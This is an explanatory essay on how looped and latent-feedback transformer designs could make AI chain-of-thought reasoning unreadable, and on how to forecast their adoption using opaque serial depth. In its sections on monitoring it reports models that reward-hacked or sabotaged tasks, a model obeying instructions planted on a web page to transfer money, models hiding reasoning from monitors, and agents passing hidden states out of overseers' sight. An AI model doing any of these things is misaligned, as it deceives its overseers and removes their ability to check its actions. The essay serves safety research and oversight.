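# Forecasting whether cheaper model architectures will make AI reasoning unreadable

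## Why current models reason in readable text

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then produce new text piece by piece. Since 2024, the most capable models have worked through hard problems in writing before giving an answer. They set out intermediate results, try an approach, and go back when they find a mistake. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It makes models much better at mathematics, programming and planning. A person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can also read it and often find out what a model is about to do and why.

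Whether AI reasoning stays readable depends partly on model architecture. Nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017, and the standard transformer's design pushes long reasoning into text. Some newer variants loosen this constraint by letting a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. They attract developers because they may perform better with the same amount of computing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses one of these variants (Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Forecasting how far these designs will spread has to start with why current models reason in text.

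### One token at a time

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, a piece of a rare one or a digit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026), uses as a test case a configuration with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, 28 layers, and 2,048 numbers to represent each token. Suppose a user asks this model for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21, a problem from Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

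The model begins by looking up each token of the question in a table and replacing it with a list of 2,048 numbers. This list, which changes from layer to layer, is the token's hidden state. The hidden states then pass through the 28 layers in order. Each layer has two parts, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write out formally. An attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's state, so that "product" and "21" can bear on each other. A feed-forward step then transforms each state on its own. Both steps add their result to the list that came in. If h is the state entering a layer, the layer computes

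h′ = h + attention(h and the states of earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. After layer 28, an output step turns the last token's state into a probability for each of the 151,936 possible tokens, and the model picks one. The whole run from bottom to top is a forward pass. It produces one token.

The model adds each new token to the end of the text and starts the next pass at layer 1. In Raschka's example, the model tries 5 and 5, finds that the sum is right but the product, 25, is wrong, and moves on to 3 and 7. The failed attempt stays in the text, so every later pass can use it.

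The model avoids a lot of repeated work by storing some results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at every pass. In its attention step, each layer derives three further lists from a token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set a weight for each one, then uses those weights to blend their values. As Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* explains, a token's key and value never change once computed, so the model keeps them in memory in the KV cache, which grows with every token.

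The KV cache carries information from earlier tokens to later ones in a form people can't read, but only to the same layer or higher. In a 28-layer model, the keys and values at layer 10 come from the states that entered layer 10. The model can use them at layer 10 when it processes a later token, and the result can reach layers 11 to 28 but not layers 1 to 9. Results from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of computation that avoids the text is therefore 28 layers long, compared with up to 28,000 layers for a chain that runs through the written tokens.

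### Why one pass can only go so far

Many problems don't need a long chain of steps. A thousand people can add up a long column of figures quickly by splitting it between them and combining their subtotals. Other problems are hard to split. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeating this on the result a thousand times. For a suitably chosen divisor, nobody knows how to avoid doing the steps in order, so extra people don't help.

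Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks to see whether this difference shows up. Shallow models could do modular addition, which splits easily into separate parts, without writing out any steps. The other tasks were repeated squaring, tracking a long series of shuffles, and working out the output of a network of logic gates. On these three, models without written steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while models using a chain of thought succeeded at all but the smallest depths.

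The theory behind the experiment comes from the study of circuits. TC<sup>0</sup> is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using AND, OR and NOT gates plus gates that turn on when most of their inputs are on. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially every known result puts transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. But Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, and with no limit on writing, a transformer can imitate any computer program. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes, however, that the number of written steps probably has to grow in proportion to the input's length for a transformer to escape its limits on many sequential problems.

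These theorems explain why there must be a limit to how much reasoning a transformer can do without writing it down, but they don't show where that limit is for a given model. The gap between the two kinds of transformer depends on unproved conjectures about circuits. The results also concern inputs that grow indefinitely, whereas a real model has a particular size and is used for a particular task. And even if a transformer could represent a computation, training might not find it.

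Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. A layer contains many such operations. Adding 2,048 numbers two at a time, for example, takes 11 rounds. Their automatic calculator gives a depth of 4,096 for the 28-layer configuration. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they put the upper bound at 11,322 + 20 · log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research used a close variant of the measure and found no openly available reasoning model above 17,000. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure has grown slowly in recent years because developers have increased reasoning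 by having models write more.

Writing out intermediate steps already helped early models solve problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems with intermediate steps and 5.2% when its trainers removed them. Today's models can solve far harder problems in a single pass, so the limit on what models can do without written steps is not fixed.

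### Necessity and propensity

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere based a safety argument on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They start from the worst things an AI system might do, such as running a sophisticated cyberattack or copying itself off its developer's servers unnoticed. These acts probably require planning, which requires working memory to store and reuse intermediate results. For long serial reasoning, a standard transformer's only working memory of that kind is the chain of thought, so some of the plan must appear in the text.

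The architecture guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the tokens, not that anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues argue that training makes this less likely, because a model that has learned to imitate human writing tends to use words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same case, but add that developers also train reasoning models to reach correct answers, which rewards whatever text helps, readable or not. So far this second kind of training has shaped the chain of thought less than imitation has, but enough of it could change that.

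Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why models reason in text. The first is necessity, meaning that a model fails at some tasks unless it writes out its reasoning. The second is propensity, meaning that a model often writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A current frontier model hardly needs to write anything to find 3 and 7, so if it writes out its attempts, it does so from propensity.

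Only necessity, where a model can't complete a task without writing out its reasoning, comes close to guaranteeing that the reasoning will be visible. A model that writes it out from habit, or propensity, may stop doing so when developers penalise long answers, or may leave out the revealing parts once it has learned that a monitor reads them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much each has contributed to the success of monitoring so far. If propensity has contributed most, the way developers train their models could matter more than the number of layers, but if necessity has, any increase in how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it down directly weakens the protection.

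Grave harm may also be possible without hard reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A system that people already trust with high-stakes decisions could do serious damage in one short step, without planning.

### What readers catch and what they miss

In practice, the chain of thought has been surprisingly explicit. Korbak and colleagues collect cases in which models that were exploiting a flaw in their training or sabotaging a task wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. A model tricked by instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Models have also written that they were probably being tested, which warns developers that behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use.

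OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) offers more systematic evidence from 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. These measured how well a monitor could predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. According to OpenAI, the reasoning is revealing because training rewards the final answer and doesn't penalise the reasoning, which puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look better. There were exceptions, including a task about flattering the user, where monitorability was very low.

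However, the text is not a transcript of the model's computation. It can be incomplete, omitting things that affected the answer, or unfaithful, giving a false account of what produced it. Researchers often test for unfaithfulness by planting a hint in the question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this test confuses omission with misrepresentation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

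Scores also vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted these scores better than model size did, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Because researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, the scores are more useful for ranking models on the same test than for estimating how often a chain of thought is faithful.

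*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the research organisation METR, suggests a less demanding standard. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for sequential work and doesn't expect a full narrative of the model's thinking. This fits the argument from necessity well, because monitoring can work despite many omissions as long as the model still has to write out the parts of a dangerous plan that are too long for one pass.

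### How a new design removes the need to write

Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on how much serial work it can do before it has to write something. When that amount rises, some tasks that used to require writing no longer do. It can rise without any change of architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) shows from several sources that models that are better at predicting text also do more without a chain of thought.

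A change of architecture can raise the limit on unwritten reasoning much further. One example is the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two stations on a railway map. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this directly once the map is large enough, and has to write out stages of the search. A model with recurrent depth can run its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that the number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of the size of the map, so going from a thousand stations to a million roughly doubles it. The model can then answer yes or no without writing out a route.

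Repeating layers a few times is harmless in itself. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor in principle than one that runs 64 layers once. The difficulty depends on the total depth, and looping makes depth easier to add because the extra passes need no extra weights.

Latent feedback goes further by passing a hidden state from the top of the stack back to the bottom at the next step, alongside the written token or in place of it. Layer 1 can then use layer 28's output from the previous step, which the KV cache does not allow. Over 1,000 steps, the chain of computation that bypasses written tokens in the example model can grow from 28 layers to 28,000, a length previously possible only by passing through written tokens.

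Engineers have ordinary reasons to let models reason in hidden states instead of text. Choosing one token from 151,936 conveys about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 32,768. Passing every intermediate result through a single token therefore looks wasteful to someone trying to get more out of each unit of computing. Recurrent depth is also appealing because, as Hashim notes, it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. Developers could adopt either change without wanting to conceal anything or training a model to deceive. The resulting model may even keep writing long, honest chains of thought. But when its chain of thought is short and innocuous, a monitor can no longer infer that little reasoning took place, because the model could have reasoned in its hidden states.

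## Setting a question that can be settled

The question of whether AI models will stop reasoning legibly is worded too vaguely to settle a bet. GPT-6 Astra, for example, still writes a chain of thought, but forecasters could disagree about whether its reasoning counts as legible. Sheffield and colleagues read OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, as evidence that it is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Raschka read the same document and saw "a bit of regression", mostly in the form of shorter and less informative reasoning.

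Scores on monitorability tests don't solve the problem. Korbak and colleagues list as open research questions how to evaluate monitorability and how much of it is enough to rely on for safety. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that monitorability depended more on the structure of the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent, which suggests that its link with architecture is weak.

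Changes in model architecture are easier to score. Forecasters can check whether any developer has released a frontier model that runs its layers more than once per token, or one that carries hidden states from step to step. The answers depend on how the model works, whichever test a researcher prefers. But a forecast about architecture addresses legibility only indirectly, so it needs a way to rank architectures by how much reasoning they could hide.

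### Counting the steps between readable points

Opaque serial depth provides that ranking. To make the measure exact, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who introduced it in March 2026, treat a model as a circuit, a network of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a function f is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes it:

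depth(f) = min<sub>C</sub> max<sub>P in C</sub> length(P)

Here C ranges over the circuits that compute f, and P over the paths in each circuit. The definition limits the circuit's size because otherwise a lookup table covering every possible input would make any function look shallow. To get opaque serial depth, the analyst applies this formula to each stretch of computation between readable points and takes the largest result.

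Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Operations that run side by side count as one step. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which takes two steps. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds of pairs, and applies the function again, which takes four. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three more, for a total depth of nine. Making a model wider therefore adds little depth compared with making it longer.

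Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so published figures are upper bounds on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 11,662 by hand and 14,856 with their automatic calculator. Comparing two models is therefore meaningful only if the same method produced both figures.

For most forecasting purposes, counting layers is enough to estimate depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that the two correlate strongly across open models, and they give rules for newer designs. Running the whole stack of layers k times multiplies the depth by k, and feeding hidden states back over n steps multiplies it by n.

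*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin that sends each token through its layers twice. Raschka reports that the model has 22 layers, so a token passes through 44. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Ouro's larger version has 48 layers and runs them up to four times, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), so a token passes through up to 192. The last row of the table below is a hypothetical model that runs 44 layers at each step and feeds its hidden states back for 1,000 steps.

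| Design | Calculation | Layers between readable points | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers run once | 22 × 1 | 22 | 1,716 |
| 22 layers run twice (Nanbeige4.2-3B) | 22 × 2 | 44 | 3,432 |
| 48 layers run four times (Ouro 2.6B) | 48 × 4 | 192 | 14,976 |
| 44 layers with feedback over 1,000 steps | 44 × 1,000 | 44,000 | 3,432,000 |

The last column applies an approximation from Sheffield and colleagues for standard transformers, in which d is the length of the hidden state and S the number of tokens in the text:

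depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂d + log₂S + 17)

Every row uses d = 2,048 and S = 131,072, which gives 44 + 17 + 17 = 78 operations per layer. Real models have different values of d and S, so the column gives only a sense of scale. Four passes through 48 layers stay just below the ceiling of 17,000 for open reasoning models, while the feedback design exceeds it by a factor of about 200.

The number of loops doesn't determine depth on its own, because a developer may loop only some of the layers. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares designs that repeat every layer with designs that repeat only the middle ones. If a 48-layer model ran its middle 24 layers four times and the rest once, a token would pass through 24 + 4 × 24 = 120 layers, compared with 192 if every layer ran four times. When the number of loops varies, Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the maximum depth used in practice.

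Equal depth also doesn't mean equal ability. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) builds a small model from four repeated layers and warns that repeating layers isn't equivalent to adding separate ones. The 44 in the table is the maximum length of a hidden chain of computation, and the model may not use that length well.

### Deciding what counts as readable

The result also depends heavily on which points the analyst marks as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of tokens at once and revises it repeatedly, passing both the draft and lists of numbers from one revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if those lists are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, though the model usually stops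 after 12 to 16.

Engels and colleagues have decent evidence for the lower figure. They restricted the lists to information about the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the model did as well as before on ability tests. They also found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4. But they caution that the result depends on specific choices in DiffusionGemma's design and training, and might not hold for later models.

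Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't wait for such experiments. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or code.
- The developer has not added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or raw hidden states.
- The developer has not modified the model to treat the output as a different type of data.

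Under this rule, DiffusionGemma has high opaque serial depth no matter what researchers manage to decode. That is arguably unfair to DiffusionGemma, but a forecast needs a stable criterion more than it needs to classify every borderline case correctly. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer will run the model can apply the rule before training starts, and new interpretability results won't change the answer.

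### What the measure misses

The rule is based on where text came from, so it doesn't account for later changes in the text. If further training turned a standard model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's opaque serial depth wouldn't change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, since nobody can know before training how garbled the text will become. Someone forecasting legibility has to treat that risk separately.

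Depth also reveals little about hidden data shared between agents, meaning copies of a model that work on a task together, because it measures the longest chain of steps rather than the total amount of work. A thousand agents could exchange hidden states and do a huge amount of unreadable computation in parallel while adding little to the longest chain. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) raises the case of agents passing each other parts of their KV caches. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also reporting the most computation that any group of models performs while communicating without readable text.

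The KV cache can also add depth within a single looped model. If all passes through the layers share one cache, an early pass over a new token might read what a late pass stored for the previous token, so information could travel back down the stack with every token the model writes. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens, even with only a few loops per token. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B tried sharing the cache, which halved its size, but kept separate caches because the model performed better. The model's depth is therefore 44 layers for a whole answer as well as for a single token.

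The measure can also count too many steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, performs a small balancing calculation twice in each of its 61 layers, at about 100 steps each time, which adds about 12,200 steps (100 × 2 × 61). Each calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could not contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

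### Four levels of lost legibility

A forecast needs a few clear categories, but depth can't define all of them because it has gaps as a measure. Four levels cover the main possibilities, from a modest increase in hidden computation to teams of agents that don't need readable messages.

Level 1 is limited looping, in which every token passes through the repeated layers the same number of times, up to a maximum of four. Nanbeige4.2-3B is at this level. Its developers found that using more than two passes brought only marginal gains and made training slower and less stable. Ouro is at the upper limit of this level. Its design includes a mechanism for stopping early, but Raschka points out that the released code runs every configured pass anyway. The limit of four is arbitrary, but a forecaster has to set a limit before the evidence arrives.

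Even two passes are a real change, because running an existing stack of layers twice doubles its depth at once. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, depth takes three to four years to double.

Level 2 is extended looping, where the model makes more than four passes or the number of passes varies. Raschka describes a 2025 research model with two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. The operator can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. At 64, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers, although the model stores only eight. Variable counts belong at this level because an operator may be able to raise them without training a new model. However, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that a looped model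 doesn't build up a hidden state over the whole answer, and that extra passes over the same token presumably stop helping at some point.

Level 3 is latent feedback that replaces much of the text. A workable threshold is that the model carries hidden states from one step to the next and writes at most half as much reasoning text as a comparable model without feedback. Coconut, a research design from Meta, does this most directly, by returning hidden states to the first layer instead of writing tokens.

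*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case, a model that feeds back its hidden state together with each written token. Wang, Cai and colleagues point out that this doesn't lengthen the total chain of computation, which already grows with every token in a standard model. But it adds a second route alongside the text that nobody can read, so opaque serial depth rises with every step. Their billion-parameter model often wrote shorter reasoning, though according to Raschka, the shortening disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The model therefore demonstrates latent feedback but doesn't clearly reach level 3. In such cases, a forecaster should record the presence of feedback separately from what happened to the text.

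At Level 4, agents communicate through hidden states. One agent sends another its activations, or part of its KV cache, instead of the written message it would send today. A monitor could then be unable to see what the agents agree to do, as well as how each one reasons.

The levels are ranked by how much an overseer could lose, and developers needn't reach them in order. A developer could go straight to level 4 by having agents built on ordinary transformers share their caches, without any looping. Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that once deeply recurrent models exist, connecting them through hidden states may be very easy.

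### Four dates for every technique

Earlier efficiency techniques can help to predict how quickly these designs will spread, but only if the same dates exist for each of them. Four are worth recording:

- **First paper:** the first public paper that applies the technique to a neural network working with language.
- **First large-scale demonstration:** the first public result from a model with at least a billion parameters. The record should include the model's size and training data, because a billion parameters was a lot in 2018 and is small now.
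- **First frontier use:** the day a developer releases a frontier model that uses the technique.
- **Use by most frontier developers:** the day on which more than half of the developers on a fixed list have released such a model. The list consists of those with a frontier model when the question opens.

The time between any two of these dates is an adoption lag. A practical way to decide which models to include is Redwood Research's test, which counts a model as near the frontier if it is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Redwood also applies this test to internal prototypes, which makes sense when the aim is oversight. Public release is better for measuring lags because outsiders can date it, though a developer may have used the technique internally for months by then.

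The choice of start date can change the measured lag by years. Raschka traces recurrent depth to the Universal Transformer of 2018. If Astra does use the technique, its first frontier use came about eight years after that paper, but less than two years after the 2025 research model described under level 2. Both start dates are defensible, though the earlier one includes years in which developers had little reason to adopt the idea, and the later one is chosen partly because success followed soon after.

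The safest rule is to date every technique from its earliest qualifying paper, or from its large-scale demonstration if a later starting point is needed. Mixing the two would make some techniques look faster than others only because they were dated differently. Techniques should be grouped by mechanism rather than name, so a paper on "looped transformers" and one on "recurrent depth" belong to the same history. Techniques that haven't reached the frontier should stay in the record with the time elapsed so far. Otherwise the average lag would include only the successes, and the forecast would be too fast.

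### Rules for secret architectures

Frontier developers often keep their architectures secret, so each date needs a label for the strength of its evidence. Use is confirmed if the developer has publicly acknowledged it, or if published weights and code let outsiders check. It is reported if a news organisation has learned of it from its own sources and the developer hasn't denied it. It is inferred if outsiders have deduced it from clues such as speed or price. Otherwise it is unknown, unless the developer has ruled it out. A company's silence about its architecture isn't evidence that it still uses a standard transformer.

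Astra is a good test of these labels. The Information claimed that it uses recurrent depth in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (September 2026). Kahn (2026) wrote in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI researchers had criticised the report for causing undue alarm and had said the company limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to admitting that Astra uses the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more guarded, writing that the depth of the company's current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

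Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Pachocki also didn't specify whether the statement covers one token or a whole answer. The right label is "reported", with level 1 as the provisional classification. Kahn writes that Pachocki promised more architectural details later. If those details confirm the report, the label should change, but the date of first frontier use should stay at September 2026 because the milestone marks when use began, not when the public learned of it.

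Because so much is unknown, a range reflects the evidence better than a single count. Suppose two of seven developers have confirmed using a technique, news reports suggest a third uses it, a fourth has ruled it out, and nothing is known about the other three. The count is two if it includes only confirmed users and three if it includes the reported one, but the actual number could be as high as six. The question of whether most of the developers use the technique would remain open, and a forecaster who assumed that the three unknown developers don't use it would be guessing.

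Secrecy also means that a forecaster should give two probabilities, one that an event will happen by a certain date and another that the public will know about it. Only the second can be scored on schedule. A question about level 1 might therefore read: "By 31 December 2028, will more than half of the listed developers have released a frontier model that runs any of its layers more than once per token, counting confirmed and reported use public by 31 December 2029?" The extra year allows time for disclosures and leaks. Independent checks could shorten the wait. Redwood Research argues that interviews with employees, backed by a channel for whistleblowers, might be enough without outsiders seeing the architecture.

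## Architectures that move reasoning out of text

The designs on the four levels come from two families: looped models, which have recurrent depth, and models with latent feedback. Looping keeps the parallel training that made transformers cheap, but in most published models the benefit fades after a few passes. Feedback allows a much longer chain of hidden reasoning but makes training more expensive.

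### Looping a token through the same layers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the usual stack of different layers with a single layer that the model applies repeatedly.

Dehghani and colleagues also let the model learn when to stop updating each token. After each step, a small trained function turns a token's hidden state into a halting probability. The model adds up these probabilities and freezes the token's state once the sum passes a threshold, while it keeps updating tokens still below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, a token with halting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 stops after three steps.

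The experiments used small models, each trained for one kind of task. On bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, a standard transformer trained on all 20 question types had an average error of 22.1%. The looped version cut this to 0.47% with a fixed number of steps and 0.29% with learned halting. The halting model took an average of 2.3 steps per token when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 when it depended on two, and 3.8 when it depended on three. In another test, predicting the last word of a passage, the halting model averaged about eight steps and had lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than models fixed at eight or nine, so the improvement didn't come just from taking more steps. But halting made the results slightly worse on translation.

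Later researchers had trouble with learned halting. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes the developers of a 2021 alternative, who called the original method "notably unstable", and notes that many later versions dropped it. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer had to decide whether a route connects two points in a network. The model could take more steps on harder problems, but it barely increased the number as the routes got longer, and from eight hops onwards it did no better than chance.

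Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, left the number of loops to the operator. Theirs is the research model with two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers that serves as the example for level 2. If r is the number of loops, it computes

e = opening(tokens)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = repeated(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r

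output = closing(sᵣ)

The repeated layers receive the input, e, on every loop, along with the progress made so far. Without e, the result would depend only on the random starting state. Geiping and colleagues chose the number of loops, r, at random throughout training, with an average of 32 and occasional much larger values, so that the model would work at many depths. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only the last eight loops.

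The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, with a heavy share of code and mathematics. The number of loops that helped depended on the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, scores levelled off after about eight loops. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, the model got nothing right with one loop and 35% to 42% right with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answer had to follow the required format. More loops were also useful when the prompt contained more worked examples. On a set of science questions, 8 to 12 loops were enough with no examples, but with 25 to 50 examples the model kept improving up to about 32 loops.

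For the GSM8K scores, the model also wrote a chain of thought, so the loops added to written reasoning without replacing it. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 1.8% on GSM8K under strict marking, compared with 9.0% for the looped model. But a token passes through 8 layers in the single-pass version and 132 in the looped model, so the comparison shows that looping helps, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

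*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to varying the number of passes from token to token. Its models use a router, a small network trained together with the rest. In one version, the router scores the tokens before each pass, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. In the other, it assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. The first version averaged 42.6% on six tests, against 40.0% for the second. But picking the highest scorers means comparing each token with later ones, which don't exist yet when the model is writing, so Bae and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective to let the router decide without them.

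Bae and colleagues tested models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the main comparison, with equal training computation, the version with up to two passes averaged 43.1%, the standard transformer 42.3%, and the version with up to four passes 41.6%. Because the two-pass version skipped work on some tokens, it could train on 27 billion tokens with the same computation the standard model used for 20 billion. It also had about half as many parameters, because the researchers used looping to shrink the model while keeping its total depth the same. At the smallest size, the standard transformer still scored higher.

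### Why the largest looped models use few passes

Ouro, the looped model from ByteDance and several universities, was trained on far more data, 7.7 trillion tokens. Zhu and colleagues began with eight passes through the layers, but training became unstable, with sudden jumps in the model's error, so they cut the number to four for the rest of training. The table gives scores for the 2.6-billion-parameter version at each number of passes. The MMLU scores measure general knowledge and are for the base model. The other two sets of scores are from competition mathematics tests and are for a version further trained in written reasoning.

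| Passes | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 49.3 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 46.0 |
| 7 | 72.9 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 24.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the second pass, though the very low one-pass scores exaggerate it somewhat because Zhu and colleagues tuned the model to answer after four passes. Scores fall beyond four passes, steeply on the mathematics tests. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes such unreliable scaling as a general problem for looped models, and especially for Ouro. An operator therefore can't get much deeper reasoning from a four-pass model just by increasing the number of passes, unless the developer has trained it at many depths, as Geiping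 and colleagues did.

Ouro also has a learned exit gate, and here it worked reasonably well. Without a correction, the gate would have drifted towards always using the last pass, because the passes it weights more heavily get more training and so improve further. Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewards spreading the exits out, then trained the gate separately to stop when another pass would bring little improvement. The smaller Ouro model scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 passes, close to its score with all four.

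Zhu and colleagues also ran small controlled experiments to find out what the extra passes do. Looped and ordinary models could memorise about the same amount, roughly 2 bits of fact per parameter, but looped models were better at combining what they had stored. In one task, models had to solve nested arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations without writing any steps. On the hardest problems, a model with three layers run once got 11% right, and one with twelve different layers got 35%. A model that ran three layers four times got 92%, using no more computation than the twelve-layer model. A chain of thought normally helps most on tasks like this, which have many similar steps in a row.

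Ouro's results on harder tests only partly support its developers' claim that the larger model matches standard models of 8 billion parameters. In mathematics, the base model scored 90.85 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, against 62.30 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, but lost narrowly on GSM8K, with 81.58 against 83.09. After training for reasoning, Ouro scored 50.3 on AIME 2025 against 66.7 for Qwen3. Qwen3 had also trained on 36 trillion tokens, so neither comparison isolates the effect of looping. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, brought Ouro no significant gain, partly because the standard software for generating text quickly is built for models in which every token takes the same path.

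*Nanbeige4.2-3B* describes the largest training run of this group, at 28 trillion tokens, and the most cautious design. Its developers stopped at two passes because further passes gained too little to justify the training problems they caused. They report that the second pass reduced the model's "token efficiency" to about 75% of a standard transformer's. They also found that training a looped model from scratch worked much better than converting a finished standard model. With two fixed passes, they could put the model through several stages of reinforcement learning.

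The resulting base model scored 53.3 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B scored 43.1. On GSM8K, it scored 92.7 to Qwen's 84.4. The developers had also improved the training data, giving more weight to mathematics and code, so looping accounts for only part of the difference.

The number of passes has fallen as training runs have grown, from an average of 32 for 800 billion tokens to four for 7.7 trillion and two for 28 trillion. These three models had different aims, so they don't establish a rule. But SMELT, a larger study from September 2026 described by Raschka, fits the pattern. Its looped models, which have up to 54 billion parameters, run the middle half of their layers twice. Developers who want efficiency currently have good reasons to use level 1 looping and few reasons to go beyond it.

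### Sending a hidden state to the next token

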